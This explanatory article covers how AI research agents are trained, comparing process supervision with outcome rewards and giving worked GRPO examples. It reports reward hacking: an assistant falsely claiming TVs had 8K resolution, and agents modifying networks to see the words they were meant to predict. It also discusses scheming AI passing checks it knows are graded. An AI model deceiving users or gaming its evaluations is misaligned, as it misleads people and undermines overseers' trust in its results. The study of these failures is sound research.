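# Supervising the research process versus rewarding research outcomes

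## Research as a chain of decisions, and two places to give feedback

A research agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to a computer, that carries out research by reading papers, writing code, running experiments and reporting the results. Training one requires a signal that marks some behaviour as better than other behaviour. An outcome reward is a score for what the agent has produced by the end of a project. Step-level feedback is a separate judgement of each choice the agent made along the way, such as which experiment to run next or when to give up on an idea. Developers can also train a model to imitate the choices in human researchers' recorded work. The term process supervision covers training on step-level feedback and on these demonstrations.

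The choice of signal matters in practice because agents already do much of the hands-on work. Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that the leading AI companies report agents writing much of their code and supporting a fast-growing number of experiments. But in a 2026 risk assessment of agents inside four of these companies, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no sign that any company let agents choose its research directions or divide its budget.

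### One project, five decisions

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes automated research as a loop in which the agent proposes a direction, implements it, observes the result and decides how to proceed. A research decision is a choice in that loop that changes the course of the project. Most of what an agent does, such as fixing a bug or moving files, isn't a research decision.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent has to test a data-filtering rule that throws out supposedly low-quality documents before a language model trains on the rest.

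1. The agent reproduces the baseline. It trains the model on the unfiltered data and checks that the benchmark score matches the one in earlier work.
2. It trains once with the rule and sees a gain of 1.4 points. This is a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights), so the gain could be luck. The agent could spend its remaining budget on a larger model, which would make a more impressive result, or on four more seeds. It chooses the seeds, and the gain holds up.
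3. As a sanity check it tries a random filter, which throws out just as many documents but picks them blindly. The gain is 1.2 points.
4. It abandons the rule, since nearly all of the benefit comes from having less data and very little from which documents go.
5. It asks why removing data helps at all.

A careless agent on the same task stops after its first filtered run and reports a gain of 1.4. It appears to have done better because it has a positive result, while the careful agent has an idea that failed and an open question. If developers reward positive results, the careless agent scores higher, and training strengthens the habit of stopping early.

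Even a reward more careful than a bare "it worked" needs a threshold for success, and where that threshold is set can matter more than the science. Kanke had six frontier models propose small experiments based on recent language-processing papers. For each experiment, the model registered in advance a threshold that the result had to pass. In one case, four set-ups tested the same idea, and three language models acting as reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of the set-ups passed with thresholds of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. A reward for passing would have penalised the agent that set itself the harder test. Across the study, the reviewers also judged the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds.

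A final score also cannot show where the research went wrong, a weakness that *Beyond Final Scores* emphasises. An agent may have chosen a poor direction, implemented a good one badly, or ignored its experimental results. The paper therefore scores these parts of the loop separately, calculating the scores from task results at every checkpoint rather than relying on anyone's judgment. This is an efficient way to get step-level information, but it is limited to what the benchmark measures. In the filtering project, the checkpoint scores would show that the random filter did slightly worse than the rule, but not that it was the most useful experiment of the project.

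### Research taste

The careful agent had no rule to follow when it chose four seeds over a larger model. Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended decisions like this one. Researchers use it to choose a problem, notice that an odd result deserves a closer look, design an experiment that separates two explanations, or drop a line of work that is going nowhere, though people often reserve the term for choosing problems. They learn it mostly from experience, and slowly, because the feedback is slow. A badly designed experiment may be apparent within a day, but a badly chosen project can take months to recognise.

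Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They distinguish it from implementation, which is the work of coding and running experiments. In their benchmark, the model under test only describes experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the rest. They compared 20 models with the best attempt by human experts on eight problems in AI development, each with a limit of 40 hours on one high-end GPU. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the expert baseline, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. So AI systems have some taste, but Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model its problem and deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results.

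Agents do less well on more open problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two unpublished research questions and found that they committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had seen this in pilot runs and had told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) offers a reason, which is that the metric an agent is optimising isn't enough to work out what to run next or which directions to abandon. An agent with only the metric tends to settle into small refinements of its current best configuration.

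Research taste also has no answer key. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next directions for recent machine-learning projects. One direction in each pair came from the project's own researchers and the other from a similar paper. Depending on the model, the researchers' direction was chosen in both presentation orders in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. In a small pilot, ten people chose it in 61% of their answers, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Trehan and Chopra avoid calling the researchers' choice correct. Training a model to match such choices therefore teaches it a preference, which may be a good one.

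### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Training on decisions requires describing a project in a form that a learning algorithm can use. The Meta paper *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) does this using the standard terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour.

At decision number $t$, the agent has an observation $o_t$, which summarizes everything the project has established so far, and picks an action $a_t$. The policy is the rule for picking actions. For a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to the different things it could write next. In Samanta and colleagues' system, the action is either a work order stating an objective, an approach and criteria for success, or a decision to stop. A separate agent carries out the order, however long that takes, and the results go into the next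 observation. The trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent saw and did, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the filtering example, "run four more seeds" is one action, and the hours of computing it starts are part of the environment.

The reward $r_t$ is a number that arrives after a decision. The sum of the rewards from that decision to the end of the project at step $T$ is the return:

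$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Under a pure outcome reward, every term is zero except the last. Samanta and colleagues also use a denser version, in which the reward at each step is the improvement over the best score so far. In the filtering project, the first filtered run would earn 1.4 benchmark points. The four extra seeds earn nothing unless one happens to score higher by luck. The random filter, the decision to abandon the rule and the question about why removing data helps all earn zero. The careful agent and the careless agent therefore finish with the same return, which is better than punishing the careful one but still gives no credit for the care. This suits the scheme's purpose of improving an artefact such as a model design, since a filter that raises the score is an improvement whatever the reason, but it becomes a problem when the product of the research is a claim.

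In training on rewards, the model attempts a task many times and each attempt gets a score. An update then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The section on rewarding the final result gives the formula. Training on demonstrations, or imitation learning, needs no score. The developer shows the model the situation a researcher faced and what the researcher did next, and an update makes that action more likely in that situation.

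At step 2, for example, a demonstration contains the decision to run four more seeds, and the model learns it directly, even if it would never have tried it unprompted. But the demonstration doesn't show how bad the alternative was, and it can't teach a decision that no demonstrator made. Reward training can find such decisions, but the model has to try them by chance first, and the method depends entirely on the score being right.

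### The spectrum from process to outcomes

The best-known statement of the choice is Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun published in April 2022 to explain the thinking behind Ought's research assistant, Elicit. The post places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers of outcome-based systems optimise them end to end and supervise only the final results. Developers of process-based systems break the task into steps that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning in those steps directly.

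Ought's example of the outcome-based end is MuZero, a system that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training tunes all three jointly for reward, so none of them has to mean anything by itself. Ought's example of the process-based end is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had never launched the same telescope before, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Similarly, a careful reviewer of the research on whether to take iron supplements trusts the answer because of the steps that led to it: clarifying the question, searching for studies, excluding those with a high risk of bias and combining the rest.

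Ought expects most real systems to fall somewhere between the two ends, and gives three cases:

| System | Outcome-based | Process-based | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Tune one neural network to return documents that users rate highly | Define how an ideal evaluator would judge a document, split this into smaller questions and train a model on each | Process-based, but user ratings set a few of the weights |
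| Question answering | Train one network to map questions to answers | Train separate networks for search queries, extracts and summaries, each on human demonstrations or feedback | Process-based, but the model learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answers |
| Business adviser | Optimise for decisions that look good in hindsight, by returns | Imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a supervisor with AI tools | Imitate people's decisions, and use predicted long-term results to choose among equally good-looking ones |

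Ought has two arguments for giving feedback on the process. First, results are often unavailable. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast about a vaccine was right, and policy decisions and AI safety research have a similar problem. But results are easy to get for tasks like keeping people watching videos. If AI can learn only from results, it will get good at tasks like that and stay poor at long-term forecasting, policy and safety research.

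The other argument is that systems game measures of results, which is known as reward hacking. A measure is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough optimiser will raise the measure in ways its designers would reject if they understood them. The careless agent is a mild case, since random deletion nearly matches its 1.4-point gain and nobody wanted that kind of improvement. Ought worries about much worse cases, in which powerful systems corrupt the sensors or institutions that do the measuring.

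The argument from missing results is weak for a filtering experiment, which finishes in days and yields a number, and *TasteVal* suggests that frontier models do well on this kind of problem. The argument is much stronger at step 5, where it might take a year to see the value of asking why removing data helps. The argument from gaming applies at every step where somebody scores a result.

Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that it beat earlier, more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. A reader of Ought's post objected that a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment may be easier to predict than a complicated process with thousands of hand-written parts, so it may be wiser to spend scarce human attention on specifying the outcome better. That seems right for tasks where someone can specify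 the outcome, but nobody has shown how to do so for most of the careful agent's decisions.

The post claims to contain "almost no new ideas" and gives most of the credit for any it does contain to the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Christiano had earlier proposed agents that choose whatever action an overseer would rate most highly, instead of pursuing a goal. Steven Byrnes (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, used the same phrase for a different idea, which he said he got mainly from Christiano. In Karnofsky's version, the steps needn't be readable. The AI might think for five hours unobserved, as long as it stays cut off from the outside world, people judge its proposed step before the consequences play out, and no later consequence feeds back into training. This second idea is now also called MONA,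 and the section on expert feedback explains it. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Byrnes says it took him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to untangle them.

### Foresight and hindsight

A foresight judgement evaluates a decision using only what the researcher could have known at the time, while a hindsight judgement also uses the result. Outcome rewards are always hindsight judgements, but feedback on individual steps can be either, depending on whether the judge gives it before or after the result is known.

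*Process Orientation*, an essay on managing software engineers, argues for judging decisions by foresight, using the basketball maxim "judge the shot while the ball is in the air". Most shots miss, so whether a shot goes in is weak evidence of whether the player was right to take it. A manager should likewise ask whether each decision was right given what the engineer knew and could do at the time.

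In hindsight, the random filter at step 3 looks brilliant because its 1.2-point gain discredited the rule. If it had gained nothing, the rule would have survived, and a judge working in hindsight might have written the check off as a wasted run. The agent's decision would have been the same either way, so a foresight judge would give it the same grade. That grade is the one worth teaching, because the agent could not have known the result when it decided to run the check.

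The argument for hindsight is that foresight depends on the judge's predictions, and the AI can influence those. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this precise. Write $s$ for the state of the world, $z$ for the person's state of mind after talking to the AI, and $U(s,z)$ for how well things can then be expected to turn out for that person. The two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

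Foresight and hindsight feedback average the same quantity, but in foresight $s$ comes from the person's beliefs $b$, which depend on $z$ and therefore on what the AI said. In hindsight, $s$ comes from a separate model of the world, $P$, which the AI's words don't affect. So an AI that learns from foresight ratings can raise its score by making people too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues tested this on small language models acting as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, the real value rose and ended positive. This hindsight method also did better in a study with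 human participants.

This evidence comes from simulated shopping, where the customer knew less than the assistant. An expert who reviews a research agent's plan is harder to fool. But the agent usually knows the project's details better than its reviewer, so a persuasive argument for running the larger model before the extra seeds could mislead the reviewer, much as a false claim about a television could mislead a customer.

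Foresight can also be poor. Kanke's agents ranked their five proposed experiments before any ran, and a separate agent then attempted them all. The agents' first choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment the auditors valued most, but there was no evidence that it did better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. These were models judging their own proposals, and human experts may do better.

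Judging decisions in hindsight is also difficult because the verdict depends on when the judge looks. As Samanta and colleagues note, a failed experiment can rule out a wrong hypothesis and make later progress possible, while an immediate gain can lead to a dead end. A judge sees a promising rule right after step 2 and a failed project after step 4, and the verdict changes again if step 5 leads to an explanation of why smaller datasets help. *Process Orientation* avoids this problem by using results differently. Managers look at how decisions of a given kind tend to turn out, update their view of which habits work, and then hold people to the better habits. For sanity checks, this would mean counting how often random filters and similar controls overturn a finding across many projects, and using that record to justify teaching the agent to run them.

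## Rewarding the final result of a project

Training on outcomes automates this kind of tally. Developers need an outcome they can score and enough finished projects to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

### What developers can score

The simplest score is a benchmark number. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026), an agent refines its solution to a task over several turns. The training system then runs the final solution and scores it between 0 and 1.

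Developers can also score how much an idea improves on a reference. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes changes to how another language model is trained. The score is $b - \ell$, where $b$ is the reference model's error on held-out text and $\ell$ is the error after the change. A separate builder model writes the code, so the score depends partly on the quality of that code.

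Scoring a whole paper is harder. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark of 15 open problems, each a follow-up that an existing paper's author proposed. The agent gets the existing paper with its code and data, and hands in a follow-up paper with its own code and logs. Graders use two rubrics. One contains the original author's conditions for a successful follow-up, and the other covers integrity, for example whether every number in the follow-up traces back to the logs.

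Peer review is the usual way to grade a paper, and it is noisy. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions, and it repeated the experiment in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

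### One score for every decision

Yang and colleagues describe the most common training rule for agents, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes $n$ separate attempts $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ at the same task, and each attempt gets a final score $r(\tau_i)$. Subtracting the group's average score gives the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = r(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(\tau_j)$$

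The average serves as a baseline. Without it, every attempt with a positive score would become more likely, including the poor ones. The update to the model's parameters $\theta$ then follows the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability of the whole attempt under the current policy, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the change in parameters that makes the attempt more likely. That probability is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The responses don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient and leave a sum over decisions:

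$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})$$

Every decision in an attempt gets the same multiplier because the advantage $A_i$ has no index $t$. In a language model, the multiplier applies to every token (word fragment) the agent wrote, so a line of logging code gets as much credit as the choice of experiment.

Suppose four agents attempt the filtering-rule project. Two behave like the careless agent, one makes all five of the careful agent's decisions, and the last crashes before deciding anything. If a positive result scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.5, so the careless attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the other two have −0.5. If instead someone reruns the work behind every claim and gives a 1 only to conclusions that hold up, only the careful attempt scores, and its advantage is +0.75, against −0.25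 for the rest. The table shows the total advantage of the attempts that contain each decision.

| Decision | Made by | Rewarding positive results | Rewarding conclusions that hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the baseline | Careful and both careless | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Run four more seeds | Careful | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| Try a random filter | Careful | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| Abandon the rule | Careful | −0.5 | +0.75 |
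| Ask why removing data helps | Careful | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| Stop after one run and report | Both careless | +1.0 | −0.5 |

More projects wouldn't fix the reward for positive results, because the score is wrong. Rewarding conclusions that hold up pushes in the right direction, but it gives the careful agent's last four decisions equal credit. The random filter would have exposed the rule without the extra seeds, yet both get +0.75. To separate them, the algorithm needs attempts that include one and leave out the other. With enough of this variation, the average update favours whatever raises the score, so the practical problem is the number of projects needed.

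### How many projects it takes

Imagine that adding a certain check raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%. A developer compares projects with and without the check, accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of projects needed for each option:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

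That is 3,120 projects in total. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so it takes about 385 projects per option to detect the effect of a check that adds ten points and about 39,000 per option for one that adds one point.

Training doesn't have to establish each decision this firmly, because it takes many small steps and the mistaken ones tend to cancel. The same projects can also inform several decisions, as long as the decisions vary independently. But each step is only a little more reliable than a guess. If each group has eight attempts, four with the check and four without, the attempts with the check do better in 42% of groups, tie in 27%, and do worse in 31%. When they do worse, the update makes a good habit less likely.

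A noisy grader increases the number of projects needed. Suppose a conference committee supplies the score, and it is as likely to accept a bad paper as to reject a good one. If two such committees disagree on a quarter of papers, each must be wrong about 15% of the time. Under that crude assumption, the number doubles to about 3,130 per option.

Each project also costs money. Lin and colleagues estimate that one training run of a fairly small language model, with 486 million parameters, takes about 45 GPU-hours. A typical reinforcement-learning set-up with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation would need 25,600 such runs, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours, costing more than $16 million. At the same price, the 3,120 projects for a single five-point decision would cost about $2 million, even if each project were only one training run.

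More hardware can't remove the delay, either, because each update has to wait for its projects to finish. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had six days for each project. A hundred updates on projects of that length would take 600 days.

### The case for results

Training on results is expensive, but it has the advantage of not requiring a theory of good research. In the right-hand column of the table, the random filter earns credit even though nobody told the algorithm what a control experiment is. Feedback on steps requires someone who can recognise a good step, and much of research taste is hard to put into words.

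Rewarding results can also credit an idea that no expert would have suggested. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, asked language models to improve GRPO for a small model learning mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped two of the algorithm's standard safeguards, which limit how far an update can move the model, and the simpler version did better in that setting. With careful tuning, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. A reviewer who knew the standard method could reasonably have rated the idea poorly.

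Experts can also wrongly approve ideas. Si and colleagues point to earlier studies in which experts reviewed language models' ideas before other researchers carried them out. The ideas often looked convincing but didn't work. On a larger scale, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

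When the measurement is sound, a result is also hard to dispute, since persuasive writing doesn't change a model's error on held-out text. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls fields with such measures "number-go-up" domains and counts much of the work on making AI more capable among them.

Measuring results reliably takes effort, however. While Si and colleagues were building their system, models repeatedly changed the network so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and wrote a test that reveals one word at a time. For the mathematics task, they put the evaluation code where the agents couldn't change it.

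### Training on executed ideas

Si and colleagues then used the results of executed experiments to train a model, the ideator, that writes research ideas in plain language. A second model, which is not updated during training, writes ten versions of the code for each idea in parallel, and the system passes on the first version that fits the existing codebase. A scheduler finds free GPUs, runs the experiment and returns the score.

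They gave it two problems. One was the mathematics task, scored by accuracy. The other was to train a small language model from scratch in 25 minutes on 8 GPUs, scored by the reciprocal of the model's error on held-out text, so higher is better.

They first used the scores in an evolutionary search, without any training. Over ten rounds, a frontier model received earlier ideas with their scores and wrote variants of the successful ones as well as new ideas. This search produced the 69.4% result, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the other task, it cut the time to reach a target error from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took only 2.1 minutes.

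Reinforcement learning did less well. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, with groups of 256 ideas on the mathematics task and 128 on the other. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the other. Both averages remained below the unmodified baselines, partly because ideas whose code failed scored zero. The best score in each round, which matters more for discovery than the average, fluctuated without improving.

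The model learned to propose safe ideas. At the start of training, 51 of 128 ideas on the language-model task were one of two simple changes (swapping one normalisation method for another, or averaging saved copies of the model). By the end, 119 of 128 were. The update rule makes this likely, because an ambitious idea with a bug in its code scores zero, the same as a worthless idea, while a modest idea that always runs ends up above the group average. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were also more likely to fail to run, and the model's reasoning got shorter during training. The researchers tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the model earlier results, but saw no clear gains in the early rounds and stopped.

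This was an easy setting for outcome training because each attempt involved only one research decision, choosing the idea. The reward still depended on both the quality of the idea and the skill of the model that coded it. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether their best ideas work on larger models.

### Predicting results instead of running them

One way to reduce the machine time spent on experiments is to run fewer of them. Yang and colleagues note that a computer can generate text for many attempts together, but each attempt's experiment needs its own machine time. They therefore use a language model, called a world model, to predict the scores of most attempts. Its random errors only slow learning, but a consistent bias teaches the agent the wrong thing however long it trains. To correct for both, they run the real experiment for about 10% of the groups of attempts and adjust the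 predictions to match. Training was 3 to 4 times faster, and the agents did at least as well as those trained only on real runs.

Good predictions need data from real experiments, which itself takes a lot of compute to produce. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments that took over 171,000 GPU-hours. Giving the models results from earlier experiments made them better at ranking new ones, raising the rank correlation with the true order by 0.27.

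Lin and colleagues trained a proposer this way, starting with 100 real experiments as evidence for the predictor. They periodically ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest, because overestimates do the most damage there. Without these checks, the predictor eventually ranked the proposer's proposals worse than chance. They tested the trained proposer, based on Qwen3.8-27B, with real runs on tasks it hadn't seen. For ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, its proposals cut the error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model to start with. The untrained proposer's proposals increased the error by an average of 7.9.

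The best of four proposals also improved, from 11.4 to 23.4, so training on results can improve the best ideas. Lin and colleagues gave extra reward to less common kinds of proposal and ranked repeats below every valid idea. This may have prevented the collapse that Si and colleagues saw, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. The trained proposer still took risks. About 39% of its proposals made the model worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol when it could consult 300 past experiments.

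### Grading a whole paper

In these systems, a result arrives soon after each idea and the measure of success is fixed in advance. The two projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had neither advantage. One project was to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become unreliable on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits and web access. The questions came from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

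The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Humans only fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. The original authors found the starting hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. There was no significant sign of reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their tests failed.

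Both papers still got a clear rejection, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to hand-picked or synthetic data, weak reasoning and writing that was hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no signal from inside the model could work. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Both agents made their key mistakes early. The agent studying personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but after a quick positive result with the first method it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent building the detector rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, based on small tests, and never reconsidered them in the 110 hours it had left. Both started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so weak tests eliminated the best ideas first. When AI reviewers criticised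 the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If developers had trained on these grades, in a group where the average paper scored 3, every decision in both projects would have become less likely, including the GPU repairs and the honest rejection of failed claims. The grade also covers faults such as exceeding the page limit. The researchers had to read the logs to find the decisions that mattered.

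AI reviewers could make such grades easier to get. The agents' own AI reviewer did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the points that the experts later made. The researchers suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything.

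The study is small, and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of its leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. When the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw most of the same failures, though this agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

### Research whose results nobody can check

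An expert can at least recognise that those two papers fail. For some research, even expert judgement of the finished work is unreliable. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Bowkis and colleagues put steering a body of research in this group, along with deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one.

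Alignment research has many such tasks because nobody can safely measure its real outcome. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what these imply. Physicists corrected their mistake about the aether through further experiments, but if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous system, the correction may come too late.

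Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes this worse. If reviewers notice a mistake, the work scores badly and training makes that kind of mistake rarer. Mistakes that reviewers miss aren't penalized, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones people can't see. Agents may also make errors that no human would, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell what it is being tested for. The argument also applies to approval of individual steps, wherever the reviewer's judgement is flawed in the same way.

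Checking every paper correctly wouldn't be enough, because papers can share an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. In an invented example, the odds of scheming start out even, and each study always gives a reassuring result if the AI is honest and does so half the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If there is instead a 20% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would be reassuring whether or not the AI is scheming, the probability is about 17%, and further papers built on that assumption barely lower it. Rewarding each paper separately can't penalise the shared error, since no single paper is at fault.

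Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into easier ones. They think neither approach is ready, because nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a task they can't grade, and existing methods for combining the easier judgements don't handle shared errors.

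Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines what produced it and can help people decide whether to trust work that is too hard for them to judge. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it, while other people can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. For AI research, Carlsmith's "process" includes more than the research steps that process supervision targets. It also includes the AI itself, how its developers made it, and how it behaves when it moves from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

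Carlsmith suggests a test that uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. Developers train an AI on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3. He also considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher, provided people could then trust it to act as that researcher would on work they can't grade. He is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, partly because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research through experiments, as they do in other sciences. But he warns that a scheming AI could behave well on level 2 because people can grade it, so they would need to detect scheming before relying on this kind of evidence.

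## Dividing a final reward among the decisions behind it

Even a trustworthy score for a finished project is a single number, so the extra seeds and the random filter earned equal credit in the filtering example. Credit assignment means working out which decisions deserve the credit or blame for a final result. Averaging over thousands of projects does this eventually. Several research groups have tried to do it within each project by giving different credit to different turns, where a turn is one message from the agent and any commands it issues.

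### Faraday

The attempt closest to real research is in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026), which trains Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter language model, to replicate published results. Faraday plans the work and hands the coding to a much larger model through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so its job is mostly to decide what to run and whether to believe the result.

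For each task, the researchers blanked out one results figure in a well-known paper and asked the agent to recreate it by running experiments. The agent had an hour and one-seventh of a high-end GPU. The researchers drew 310 tasks from 100 papers, trained on the 242 from machine learning, and held back the 68 from AI for science, which includes weather forecasting and materials discovery. The original experiment often takes far longer than an hour, so the agent had to decide what it could shrink without losing the effect the figure shows.

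A scaled-down experiment won't reproduce the original numbers, so the researchers couldn't score attempts by comparing curves. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7 used the paper to write a rubric for each task, without seeing the missing figure. The rubric covers how the plot looks, whether it supports the paper's claim, how faithfully the agent followed the paper's method, effort and integrity. For example, one figure compares two versions of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, on a timing task. An agent gets full marks for implementation if it builds both versions and trains them on that task, half marks if it uses the same off-the-shelf network for both, and none if it switches to an unrelated task such as recognising handwritten digits.

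When an attempt ends, an LLM judge based on GPT-5.5 gets ten minutes in the agent's workspace, where it can read the code, the full log and the original figure, and rerun the code. It scores each part of the rubric from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward. In the last part of training, the researchers averaged three runs of the judge per attempt. Three runs were about as steady as eight runs of a simpler judge that had the same instructions for every task.

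The judge also gives each turn a weight for its part in the result. If turn $k$ has weight $u_k$ and contains $n_k$ tokens, the training code rescales the weights so that

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

The average weight per token is therefore 1. The code averages the weights over the three judge runs and multiplies the advantage by the result, so $A_i$ in the GRPO formula becomes $u_{i,k}A_i$. Some turns gain influence and others lose it, but the attempt's total influence on the update stays about the same.

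Suppose the careful agent's five decisions took 1,000 tokens, and the judge thinks the random filter mattered four times as much per token as anything else. With the advantage of +0.75, the credit comes out like this:

| Decision | Tokens | Judge's weight | Rescaled weight | Credit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the baseline | 400 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.47 |
| Run four more seeds | 200 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.47 |
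| Try a random filter | 200 | 4 | 2.5 | +1.88 |
| Abandon the rule | 100 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.47 |
| Ask why removing data helps | 100 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.47 |

By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. The 73% is less informative because Faraday had trained on those tasks. On the held-out tasks, its average lead was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5, and 24 rounds of automatic prompt improvement didn't meaningfully help GPT-5.5 catch up. Faraday had trained against this same judge, though, so part of its lead may come from learning what that judge scores highly. A small human study, described later with the costs of expert labels, partly supports the judge's verdicts.

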